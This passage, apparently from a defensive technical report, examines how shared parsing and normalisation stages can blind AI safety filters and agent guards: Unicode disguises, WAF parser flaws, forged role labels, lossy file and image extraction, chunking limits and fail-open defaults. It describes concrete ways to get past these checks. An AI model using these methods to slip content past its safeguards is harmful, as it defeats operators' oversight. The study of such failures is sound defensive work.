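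The averages combine very different results. With look-alikes, the canonicaliser reduced the changed predictions from 5.5% to zero. With a heavy combination of disguises, it reduced them only from 12.4% to 7.8%. It made no difference when the disguise stripped the Polish accents, because Górski and colleagues chose not to reverse this. They judged the stripping to be lossy and found that the classifier already handled it well.

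They call their test "a partly closed loop", because the canonicaliser reverses changes they made themselves. The classifier had also seen three of the six disguises in training. The results therefore don't show how the canonicaliser would perform against someone who studies it and looks for a disguise it doesn't cover.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, 2026) addresses this problem with an experiment on Laya, an open model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Software may act on Laya's choice without human review, so a disguised text can do damage even though Laya isn't a safety filter. Khan and Akhil P used 566 test items and sorted their attacks into families, some of which they didn't use when designing the defences.

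Their first sanitiser, a program that cleans the text before the model reads it, uses rules based only on the permitted families. It removes zero-width spaces, replaces Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words, shortens repetitions and deletes sentences containing certain suspicious phrases. They recorded a hash of its code before they had results for the other families, and did not change it afterwards. A second, broader sanitiser applies NFKC, removes all invisible format characters and covers more look-alikes. They also wrote this one before seeing any results, but with the full list of families in mind.

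The table gives attack success rates for two unseen families. For Unicode disguises, the rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. For obfuscated instructions, it is the share that changed to the option the attacker wanted.

| Unseen family and model version | No sanitiser | Sanitiser fixed in advance | Sanitiser written with the families in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode disguises, fine-tuned model | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
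| Unicode disguises, released model | 36.2% | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Obfuscated instructions, fine-tuned model | 15.5% | 11.3% | 15.5% |
| Obfuscated instructions, released model | 29.0% | 17.1% | 21.3% |

The fixed sanitiser removed about a third of the damage from unseen Unicode disguises, while the broader one removed nearly all of it. The broader sanitiser shows what such rules can achieve when their author knows what to expect, so the fixed one is a better guide to how an existing normaliser will handle a new disguise. On obfuscated instructions, however, the broader sanitiser did worse than the fixed one, and on the fine-tuned model it did not help at all.

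Khan and Akhil P found that training the model on character-level noise reduced the success rate of Unicode disguises by only 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 11 for the fixed sanitiser. Their averages understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If an attacker could always choose the most effective of 34 unseen strings for each item, the success rate against the fine-tuned model behind the fixed sanitiser rose from 18.3% to 84.2%.

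The attack families are small and handwritten, and language models produced the test items and their labels, so the exact percentages may not hold for other systems. Both studies also put the canonicaliser in front of only one model at a time, so neither measures how often several filters behind it would fail together.

### The cost to ordinary users

Many characters that a strict normaliser removes have ordinary uses. Unicode builds the emoji of a woman at a computer from a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, so removing the joiner leaves two separate emoji. Persian writers use a related character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep the prefix and stem of many verbs from running together. Several Indian scripts use both characters to control the shapes of letters.

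Normalisation can also change a word's meaning by removing accents or swapping alphabets. Without its accent, the Polish word "sąd" (court) becomes "sad" (orchard). A rule that replaces every Cyrillic look-alike with its Latin counterpart turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English word "cop".

The Unicode Consortium notes that mathematicians use some compatibility characters to express differences in meaning. A physics student may write ℋ for an energy density and H for the total energy, and NFKC turns both into H.

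The four Unicode forms leave plain ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation) unchanged, so they are less likely to damage source code. The extra steps in a canonicaliser can still damage it. For example, a rule that shortens repeated characters could change "a == b" to "a = b". In many programming languages, the first tests whether two values are equal, while the second overwrites a with b. A rule that replaces digits with letters could also change a bolt's part number from "C4F3" to "CAFE", and the furniture company's filters might then block discussion of the bolt.

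The evidence on how often this happens is thin. All 520 prompts in the Baszta test were harmful, so it could not measure wrong refusals of harmless messages. Khan and Akhil P found that the fixed sanitiser left accuracy on undisguised items unchanged, and that the broader one changed it by at most 0.4 percentage points. Their items included 120 from a multilingual set, but the model only had to pick each answer from a short list, for example to say whether a customer was pleased. A lost accent or exponent would rarely change that choice. Such losses would cause more errors in a chat assistant that has to solve an equation or correct a program.

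Tests on typical text can also miss the users who are most affected. Louck and colleagues' scanner wrongly blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts, but it blocked 12% of 50 harmless texts that they chose for variety, which included several languages, developer documentation and reviews full of emoji. The scanner's keyword rules caused these errors, not its normalisation, and 50 texts are too few for a precise rate. Even so, an operator who tests a normaliser only on ordinary English messages could easily overlook the same groups of users.

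Context-sensitive rules do less damage. The fixed sanitiser in Antares-Smaug replaces Cyrillic look-alikes only inside Latin words, so it leaves Russian sentences unchanged. For identifiers such as user names, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) sets out limited contexts for joining controls, and a normaliser could similarly keep joiners between emoji and in the scripts that need them. Some cases remain ambiguous under any such rule. If a message contains the word "сор", only the surrounding words can show whether the writer meant the Russian word for litter or the English word "cop".

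## How parsing of messages, files and long inputs goes wrong

Parsing errors tend to affect more text than normalisation errors, because a faulty parser can remove a whole field from the input of every filter, while a faulty normaliser may disguise just one word.

Some of the best-documented cases come from web application firewalls, which check requests to a website before the site's own software acts on them. ModSecurity, an open-source firewall engine, parses each request into named variables, such as the URL path or the contents of a form, and the firewall's rules check those variables. Many operators use the free Core Rule Set (CRS) from the OWASP foundation, which is maintained separately from the engine. This setup matches layout (b), because one parser feeds many rules and the website receives the original request.

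### Finding where each field begins and ends

A web address has a path, which names a page, and sometimes a query, which follows a question mark and adds details. A path can itself contain a question mark if the sender percent-encodes it as %3F. Suppose the furniture company's website receives a request for this address:

/reviews/sale%3FSofia

A program that follows the standard finds no question mark in the address, so it treats the whole address as the path and then decodes it to "/reviews/sale?Sofia". According to MITRE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-1019* (2024), ModSecurity versions 3.0.0 to 3.0.11 decoded the address before separating the path from the query. ModSecurity would therefore split this address at the decoded question mark and report the path as "/reviews/sale". A rule that searched the path for "Sofia" would find nothing, although the website would still read the name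 in the path.

The flaw affected every rule that inspected the path. Version 3.0.12 fixed it by changing the engine instead of the rules. ModSecurity's *Releases* describes the fix as a change in the behaviour of two path variables, REQUEST_FILENAME and REQUEST_BASENAME. A third variable, which holds the raw address, was already correct, and MITRE suggests deriving the other two from it as a workaround. The flaw endangered only websites that used parts of the path to build something like a database query.

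The CRS developers sent a working demonstration to Trustwave, which maintained ModSecurity at the time, on 13 November 2023. Trustwave rejected the report on 29 November, calling the behaviour an anomaly without security impact, but accepted the security impact two days later. Faults like this are easy to dismiss because the engine keeps running and no individual rule contains a bug.

Coraza, a separate engine that can run the same rules, has had a different fault in the same variable. In an example from Mondoo's *CVE-2025-29914*, Coraza shortened a path beginning "//bar/uploads/" to one beginning "/uploads/" before applying the rules. Two slashes often introduce the name of a server, so the parser presumably mistook "bar" for a server name. GitLab's *OWASP Coraza WAF has parser confusion which leads to wrong URI* warns that the wrong value could let requests bypass rules. Coraza 3.3.3 fixed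 the fault. The known faults in the two engines affect different addresses, so a firewall with two independent parsers would probably have caught some requests that a firewall with one missed.

Web forms often use the multipart format, which divides a request into parts, each with its own headers. Two flaws from 2026 show the difference between a fault in the parser and a fault in a rule.

ModSecurity's *About CVE-2026-52747 and 2026-52761* (2026) describes a parser that silently removed line breaks from form fields. If a customer typed "Café" on one line and "table" on the next, the engine would check its rules against "Cafétable", and a rule for the whole word "Café" would miss it. The website would still receive the line break. The engine has variables that flag malformed forms, but it did not set them in this case.

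Debian's *CVE-2026-52747* traces the fault to code that overwrote some reserved bytes instead of adding to them. Any rule that read the common variables ARGS or ARGS_POST could miss content that depended on a line break. Version 3.0.16 fixed the parser. MITRE's *CVE-2026-52747* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-180, the same validate-before-canonicalise error as in the "Caf&eacute;" example.

The other flaw was in rule 922110 of the Core Rule Set, which checks that each part of a form declares one of four permitted character encodings. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) explains that the rule stored each part's declaration in the same place, so each one overwrote the previous one. The rule therefore checked only the final part's declaration. The corrected version stores every declaration separately and checks them all. The CRS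 developers reviewed their other rules and found none with this fault.

The damage still extended beyond rule 922110, which exists to keep out encodings in which other rules may fail to recognise an attack. When it missed such an encoding, the other rules could receive text they could not interpret. A filter that checks an assumption for other filters is therefore effectively part of the shared stage, and an operator should test it as thoroughly as the parser.

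CRS has added more checks of this sort. *CRS versions 4.6.0 and 3.3.6 have been released* (Monachesi, 2024) reports that a backslash in an attachment's name could let the name go undetected. In response, the developers blocked backslashes in file names and added a rule that detects any non-ASCII character in a part's header. Since July 2026, the rule set has also checked by default that paths and form fields contain valid UTF-8 (OWASP CRS, *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS and 3.3.10 released*, 2026). Refusing ambiguous input is simpler than trying to interpret it as every possible website would, but an innocent attachment called "Café.pdf" may trigger the rule about non-ASCII headers.

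An older flaw left the whole request body (the part that contains form fields and uploads) uninspected. The Core Rule Set includes optional packages that switch off certain checks for particular programs to avoid false alarms. In the package for Drupal, a program for managing websites, three rules disabled inspection of the body whenever the request's path ended like that of a Drupal upload page. Because of a missing instruction, the rules also ran on sites that had never enabled the package.

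OWASP CRS's *CVE-2021-35368 CRS request body bypass* (2021) explains why this was dangerous. Some web servers accept extra text after the name of a page, and some applications ignore it. If that text resembled the address of a Drupal upload page, the firewall stopped inspecting the request body, which disabled every rule that read it, while the application processed the request as usual. The developers tried for hours to produce the Drupal requests that the three rules were meant for, without success. They removed those rules and added the missing instruction. OWASP CRS's *Disabling Request Body Access in ModSecurity 3 Leads to Complete Bypass* (2021) describes a problem with ModSecurity 3's own switch for body inspection.

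Parsing faults have recurred in ModSecurity for years. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity Request Body Parsing* covers several more, each of which could let an attacker evade some rules. They came to light in a year when a bug bounty programme focused mainly on the Core Rule Set. Some faults appear only on certain machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52761* (2026) describes a shared text conversion that gave wrong results on 32-bit Intel computers because the code measured the size of a memory address instead of the space available for the text. An address takes up four bytes on those computers and eight on 64-bit ones, where the larger number presumably happened to be enough. A developer who tested the conversion only on a modern laptop would therefore have missed the fault.

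### Assigning text to a speaker or source

An AI service must track who wrote each piece of text. The furniture company's standing instructions to its assistant may include the Café table's release date and an order not to reveal it. The same date in an answer to a customer is a leak. A filter can't distinguish these cases by the words alone, so it relies on the role the parser assigns to each message.

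Many classifiers accept only a single block of text, so a shared stage may join the messages of a conversation and put a plain label, such as "Customer" or "Staff", before each one. If a customer pastes in an old e-mail exchange that uses the same labels, the joined text will seem to include messages from the staff, and a filter that skips staff messages will skip part of what the customer sent. The target model still receives the original list of messages, which shows that the customer sent the whole exchange. The service can avoid the error by keeping roles in separate fields or by escaping any labels inside a message.

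A parser can also keep the right label but drop the rest of the conversation, as the Databricks gateway does by design when it sends its judges only the last user message. If a customer writes "I'll call the Café table the French one" and later asks "When does the French one go on sale?", the filters receive only the question. The model receives both messages, so it can identify the table.

In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested how guards for AI agents behave when one source of text is missing. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, and a guard approves or blocks each call before it runs. The guard normally receives the user's request, the task history and the proposed call, often with a sentence or two in which the agent explains its reasons. Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the explanation, left everything else unchanged, and compared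 the decisions of eleven guards.

Their main test used two sets of examples. In AgentDojo, with 1,220 steps, the danger comes from hostile instructions in material that the agent has read. In AgentHarm, with 718 steps, the user's own request is malicious. Without the explanation, the share of harmless AgentDojo calls that the guards blocked changed as follows:

- for AgentDoG, a small specialised guard, it rose by 11.9 percentage points;
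- for two general-purpose models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Llama 4 Maverick, it rose by 5.0 and 3.6 points;
- for Claude Sonnet 5, it fell by 3.2 points.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger attribute Claude Sonnet 5's improvement to explanations that repeated the hostile instruction and so made harmless calls look suspicious. The same missing field can therefore make one guard stricter and another more lenient.

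A further test suggests that losing one field may do little damage until a second is also missing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that removing the explanation reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's detection rate for harmful AgentHarm calls by 4.4 percentage points when the user's request was also missing, but had no measurable effect when the request was present. They ran this test on only one model, but the result is a reason to test combinations of missing fields as well as single ones.

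### Extracting content from documents, images and sound

To read a file, a program must identify its type and then follow the rules of that format. Jana and Shmatikov studied both steps in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (2012). They found 45 ways to get a malicious file past antivirus software, and each of the 36 popular scanners they tested was vulnerable to some of them.

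The scanners made two kinds of error: they mistook the type of a file, or they identified the type correctly but parsed the file differently from the operating system or application that would later open it. The malicious code was unchanged and often easy to recognise, so a longer list of known viruses would not have helped. All the scanners interpreted files with code separate from the program that would use them. The study doesn't imply that any single file got past all 36 scanners.

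A PDF page can store its text as characters, as a picture, or as both. A program that extracts only the characters returns nothing for a scanned page stored only as a picture. If the service then treats the page as empty, all the filters pass it, even though a model that accepts images can read the text.

Extraction can also put the right words in the wrong order. Suppose a brochure has two columns, and the left one begins with these two lines:

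- "The Café table is"
- "not on sale yet."

The right one begins:

- "The oak desk is"
- "in stock today."

On a two-column page, a program that reads straight across produces "The Café table is The oak desk is not on sale yet. in stock today." A filter given this text can't determine which product is in stock, while a model that processes the page as an image probably can.

Audio raises a similar problem, because text filters need a transcript. If a secret product is called "Sofia" and the speech recogniser was not trained on that name, it may write "sofa", making a question about the product look like thousands of ordinary questions about sofas. A target model that processes the recording directly may still recognise the name.

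Images cause a less obvious error. Many image classifiers accept only small pictures of a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so a shared stage may shrink each picture once and send the result to all of them. The simplest method copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and ignores the rest. For an original of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, the share of pixels that it uses is

224² / 4,000² = 50,176 / 16,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

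The other 99.7% have no effect on what the classifiers receive. Suppose a customer sends a close-up of a fabric with black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. The fabric looks grey from a distance. A program that shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width by keeping every fourth pixel keeps stripes of only one colour, so the classifiers may receive solid black. A program that averages the pixels in each area produces grey.

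Earlier research had shown that an attacker could design a picture that turns into a different one when software shrinks it. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced this to how scaling programs compute each new pixel from a small window of old ones. If the window has a fixed width and the picture shrinks by a factor larger than that width, the pixels between windows don't affect the result. The researchers recommended methods whose windows cover every pixel, such as averaging. For services that can't change their scaling method, they proposed a filter that first replaces the pixels the method will use with typical values from their surroundings.

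In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz later tested such defences together with the classifier behind them. Most of the defences failed against an attacker who exploited weaknesses in the scaling and the classifier at the same time. Averaging is still worth using because it keeps the small picture close to the large one, but it does not correct a classifier that misjudges the small picture.

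Even perfect averaging loses fine detail. A letter 40 pixels high in the original is about two pixels high after the reduction described above, too small to read. If the target model receives the picture at a higher resolution, as in layout (b), it may read small print that none of the classifiers can. Adding classifiers with the same input size doesn't help, but a text-recognition step that works on the full-size picture might.

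### Cutting long input into pieces

A filter's input window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Meta's model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects attempts to override a model's instructions, gives a window of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a large model from November 2025, gives a window of up to one million tokens. An input that filled the larger window would be almost 2,000 times as long as the smaller one.

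If a service cuts text off at 512 tokens, the filter processes only about 0.05% of a one-million-token input. Meta recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them in parallel so that the classifier can process all of it. Splitting still loses information at the cuts and any meaning that depends on passages far apart.

If a long input is split into pieces of w tokens that don't overlap, a passage of k tokens at a random position is cut with probability (k − 1) / w, provided that k is no larger than w. With pieces of 512 tokens, this is about 0.8% for a name of five tokens and about 19% for a paragraph of 100 tokens. If each piece instead repeats the last k − 1 tokens of the piece before it, every passage of k tokens appears whole in at least one piece. This requires more computation, because an overlap of 256 tokens, for instance, roughly doubles the number of 512-token pieces.

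Overlap between pieces doesn't help a filter connect distant passages. Suppose page 3 of a supplier's long manual states that "the French table" means Café, and page 200 gives a release date for the French table. No piece contains both facts, so a filter may pass every piece. The model receives the whole manual and can combine the two facts.

Splitting also increases false alarms. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces, and that its errors are independent. For a harmless document of 1,954 pieces, the probability of at least one false alarm is

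1 − 0.999¹⁹⁵⁴ ≈ 86%

To wrongly block only 1% of such documents, the operator would need a filter that flags about one harmless piece in 195,000. A filter that lenient would probably also miss more harmful pieces. The pieces of one document resemble each other, so the errors are unlikely to be independent, and the true figure may be considerably lower than 86%.

When a service splits the text once for all its filters, the splitter becomes a shared stage, and the pieces have to fit the filter with the smallest context window. A language-model judge that could have processed a whole manual then receives the same fragments as a small classifier and misses the same connections between pages. The simplest remedy is to split the text separately for each filter, so that only those with small windows receive small pieces.

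### How a parser can repair its filters

The main experiment in ToolRosetta shows how much a parser can help a filter, whereas the cases so far give reasons to distrust parsers. AI agents that write code often act through one or two general tools that run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or a short program. A hotel reservation may reach the guard as a line of code instead of a record with a tool name and labelled fields. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether this difference in format changes the guard's verdict.

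A program rewrote each call as a Python call and as a shell command, then parsed each new version and compared the result with the original record. All 6,764 calls that it could convert passed this check, so any change in a verdict came from the way the call was written. The study also measured how often verdicts changed after trivial edits, such as an added space, to make sure that the effects were larger than ordinary variation.

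The table shows results for the shell form on AgentDojo. The changes are in percentage points.

| Guard | Harmless calls blocked in original form | Change in harmless calls blocked | Change in harmful calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
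| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first five are specialised guards, and four of them blocked far more harmless calls when the same action arrived as a shell command. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless calls. None of the four caught fewer harmful calls, so the immediate damage was to usefulness rather than safety. But an operator whose agent can hardly work may well loosen the guard or switch it off.

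StepGuard, a guard with four billion parameters, barely changed, so the large shifts are not a general property of small guards. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five specialised guards are too few to show why it differs. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron performed poorly on the original calls, partly because they were designed to judge whole plans or histories instead of single steps. Their results are better evidence of instability than of how they would perform in their intended role.

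The remedy was a forty-line parser that turned each line of code back into the original record. The guards then received the same input as they would have without the rewriting, so they returned their original verdicts. This result follows from how Demirkiran and Ernstberger constructed the test, and they state that the parser is no defence for arbitrary code. The result still strongly supports parsing before judging, because a short, ordinary program removed an error of 21 to 47 points without any retraining.

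The guards then depend on those forty lines. StepGuard, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron already depend on a parser because they accept only parsed records. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger described the calls in ordinary sentences, these four could not give a verdict, while the seven guards that read free text changed few of their verdicts.

A wrong record is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the furniture company's agent writes two commands on one line, one to order a fabric sample and one to cancel a customer's order. A parser that expects a single command per line might return only the sample order. Every guard would check and approve that order alone, and the computer would carry out both commands.

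The check that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used to build their test could catch this error in a working service. After parsing a command, the service would rebuild it from the record and compare the result with the original. In the example, the rebuilt command would lack the cancellation, which would show that the record was incomplete. The check can't catch every mistake, because the parser and the computer may interpret the same characters differently even when the rebuilt command matches the original.

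Whether the parser is worth adding therefore depends on the guards behind it. TS-Guard needs a parser if its agent writes shell commands. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its AgentDojo verdicts in either form, so a parser would add a new way to fail without fixing anything on that test.

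## What gets through when the shared stage fails

When a parser or normaliser fails, the filters behind it may receive nothing, part of the request, altered content, or content attributed to the wrong source. The harm depends on which checks still work on the input they receive.

### Four failures and five checks

Suppose the furniture company's assistant now serves both customers and staff, and can pay refunds. A shared stage extracts the text of each request, normalises it, and records whether a customer or a member of staff wrote it. The target model receives the original request, as in layout (b). The company runs five checks:

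- Keyword rules block any customer's message that names a secret product.
- A prompt-attack classifier looks for text that tries to override the company's instructions to the assistant. It skips staff messages, because staff may change those instructions.
- A harm classifier looks for threats and abuse in every message.
- An answer classifier blocks abusive answers. It also blocks details of secret products unless a member of staff asked for them.
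- An action gate allows refunds of up to £100 for anyone, but larger ones only if a member of staff asks.

The last two check what the model produces, but they rely on the shared stage's record of who asked.

| What the shared stage passes on | Keyword rules | Prompt-attack classifier | Harm classifier | Answer classifier | Action gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Works | Works |
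| Part of the text | Work on that part only | Works on that part only | Works on that part only | Works | Works |
| Altered text | Miss altered names | May still work | May still work | Works | Works |
| A customer's text credited to staff | Disabled | Disabled | Works | Blocks abuse but not secrets | Allows large refunds |

If the stage extracts no text from a customer's scanned letter, the three input checks have no text to process. The answer classifier can still block the Café table's release date, and the gate can still block a £300 refund. If the stage alters the text instead, the two input classifiers may recognise a bad request from the words around the error, unless the alteration has caused a collision.

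Attributing a customer's text to staff affects more of the pipeline than giving the filters no text. The filters still receive every word of the request, but four of the five checks no longer work fully. The company could protect the gate by taking the person's identity from its login system instead of the parser.

The documented limits of commercial filters can have similar effects without any fault. Google Cloud's Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers, skips any file or text larger than 4 MB. Its filters for prompt attacks, harmful content and child sexual abuse material each have a limit of 10,000 tokens, while its filter for sensitive data has a limit of 130,000. A 50,000-token contract therefore exceeds the limits of three filters. If one of these filters finds no match, it reports that it skipped the check rather than that it found nothing. An application that looks only for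 matches would treat a skipped check the same as a clean result.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets developers tag the parts of a prompt that its filters should check. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, the filters don't process anything outside the tags, so one misplaced tag can hide a passage from all of them. AWS recommends using a new random tag for each request, which makes it harder for a user to imitate it.

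If a developer forgets to add any tags, most of the filters process the whole prompt. The prompt-attack filter is an exception because a developer's own instructions can closely resemble an attack, and the filter needs the tags to separate them from the user's text. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that, for two of the ways to call a model, this filter does not check untagged prompts for attacks.

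The source of a passage can also determine which checks a service runs on it. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from October 2024, describes a system that parsed each conversation by role. The system checked the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For text tagged as a document, it offered only a check for hidden instructions. If the parser had mislabelled the latest user message as a document, the system would not have run those four checks on it.

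### Why one fault can expose many subjects

A classifier's weaknesses often depend on the subject of the request. For example, a harm classifier trained on few examples of insurance fraud may miss it but still catch threats. A fault in the shared stage usually affects requests in a particular form, whatever their subject. If the stage can't read scanned letters, the input checks will pass a scanned threat, a scanned question about the Café table and a scanned attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Someone who discovers the fault with one of these can use it for the others.

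AI developers use "universal" for a similar property of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three levels. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

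A draft severity scale from Anthropic treats universality as one of four factors in rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, also called universality, or how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works on;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack;
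- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it.

A fault in a shared stage would probably score high for breadth, because it doesn't depend on the subject of the input. It may also score high for ease of weaponisation, because ordinary parsing code fails the same way every time. Its discoverability would vary, because some parser faults appear only with very unusual files.

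If a jailbreak gives attackers no new capability, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however high it would score on these factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw then would have received a higher rating, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it at the time. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

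A jailbreak is called universal because of what it unblocks, and a fault in the shared stage is only one possible cause. Another could be a gap in the training data of every classifier. A shared fault can also be narrow. If the stage garbles only the name of one secret product, the fault exposes only that product. Even a fault that affects every subject produces a universal jailbreak only if the model then complies with the requests.

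### What may still stop the request

Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer of protection alongside access controls, safety training for the model, and offline monitoring, which looks for misuse after it happens. A fault that defeats every input filter may leave the other three layers in place.

The model's own refusals can stop some requests. In the test by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, a small model with no filter answered 73.2% of harmful prompts, so about 27% still failed. If an answer classifier caught 90% of the harmful answers, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded would be

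0.732 × 0.1 ≈ 7.3%

An attack success rate of about 7% is much better than 100%, but a determined person could try again. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, the first success would take about 14 attempts on average. The model may also refuse requests in an unusual form less reliably if its safety training included few of them.

Checks on answers and actions help only if the operator has switched them on. Microsoft's Foundry service offers checks at four points: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final answer. In June 2026 the two tool checks were still in preview. In Microsoft's example, an agent's settings cover violence in the input and final answer but not at the two tool stages, so Foundry doesn't scan tool calls or responses for violence. If a fault hid a violent request from that agent's input check, only the model's refusal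 could prevent a harmful action before it happened.

Anthropic's draft scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's severity if it combines with other known weaknesses to create a much greater risk. This could apply to a fault in a shared stage. The fault might do little harm on its own because the model refuses most of the requests, but it would become more serious if someone also found a way around those refusals.

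### The public record

As of October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a single normalisation fault defeating all of a leading AI developer's classifiers. Two claims from June 2026 about Claude Fable 5 do not establish one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models.

Shortly after the release, a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the model's restrictions and obtained useful information on several dangerous subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content.

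In its reply, Anthropic distinguished the model's conversational refusals from its classifiers, which run separately, and said that overcoming the refusals did not disable the classifiers. A fault in a shared stage would instead defeat the classifiers and leave the refusals in place. The classifiers could be separate from the model and still share a parser or normaliser with each other.

The other claim came from researchers at Amazon, who reported getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users. Anthropic later said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the work was routine and defensive. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said that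 day that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its safeguards as sound. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and also considered them extremely strong. Neither SecurityWeek nor Anthropic attributes either claim to a parsing or normalisation fault. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. If a shared stage had lost the content, a new classifier behind that stage could not have recovered it, so the success of this repair suggests that the cause was something else.

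The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen. A developer that found and fixed a fault of this kind would have little reason to publish the details, and might not be able to tell whether anyone had exploited it.

### When a check cannot finish

The system can detect some failures, such as a parser crash or a filter timeout. The operator then has to choose between failing open, which lets the request through, and failing closed, which blocks it.

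Suppose the furniture company's parser crashes on 0.1% of ordinary requests. Out of one million requests, failing closed blocks 1,000. If 100 of the million are harmful and crash the parser at the same rate, failing open lets through an average of 0.1 harmful requests because of crashes. On these figures, failing open seems much better.

Now suppose that the senders of 20 of those harmful requests know how to crash the parser. Failing open lets all 20 past the input checks, and many more may follow if the method spreads. Failing closed stops them, but also blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Blocking that many may be excessive when the aim is to protect the name of a table, but not when it is to prevent help with a serious attack.

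A shared stage makes it cheaper to fail closed. If three filters used separate parsers that each crashed independently on 0.1% of requests, and any crash blocked the request, the share of requests blocked would be

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

This is about 3,000 requests per million, compared with 1,000 for one shared parser. An operator who moves to separate parsers may therefore feel more pressure to fail open.

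Several major providers fail open by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* (April 2026 version) explains that if the filtering system in its Azure OpenAI service is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign is an error message in the field for filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for it. The 2024 version described the same behaviour.

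Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (October 2026 version) describes a similar policy. The platform skips Model Armor and continues if the service is unavailable in the region, temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts or answers. In blocking mode, the integration still reports configuration errors, such as missing permissions. It also doesn't support screening prompts that contain documents or uploaded files, so developers have to send those to Model Armor themselves.

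OpenAI's open-source guardrails library lets the developer choose what happens when a guardrail fails to run. By default, the library records that the guardrail did not trigger and continues with the request. OpenAI's *Quickstart* (February 2026 version) calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", a confusing name because many readers would expect a fail-safe system to stop. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error. Databricks' gateway, by contrast, fails closed.

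Failing closed can make a service unavailable. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co blog post, 2026) describes a typical outage in which the main model works normally but every request fails for forty minutes because the safety classifier in front of it has timed out. It also points out that someone could deliberately trigger blocks to make a service unusable. The post recommends choosing a policy for each use according to the harm at stake, and counting every request that bypasses a check.

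The post suggests falling back on a simpler check, such as keyword rules, when the main filter fails. This works if the classifier has crashed. If the shared parser has crashed, the simpler check will have nothing to check unless it can read the request another way.

Whether to retry depends on why the check failed. If a filter times out because the service is busy, a second attempt may succeed, but a parser that crashes on a particular file will probably crash on it again. The service should block that file or send it to a person after one or two attempts.

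### Logs that repeat the mistake

A log that stores only the processed copy of each request contains the same error that misled the filters. If the stage has deleted "<Café>" from a customer's question, an auditor who reads the log will find only an ordinary question about a table. Running a better classifier on the log won't help either. Offline monitoring that uses this log is effectively another filter behind the shared stage.

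The company might still notice the problem if it also logs answers, since an answer that mentions the Café table would look odd beside a question that does not. It would be much harder to find other customers who used the fault but received a refusal or a vague answer. If the company had kept the original requests, it could repair the stage, rerun them and look for any whose text came out differently.

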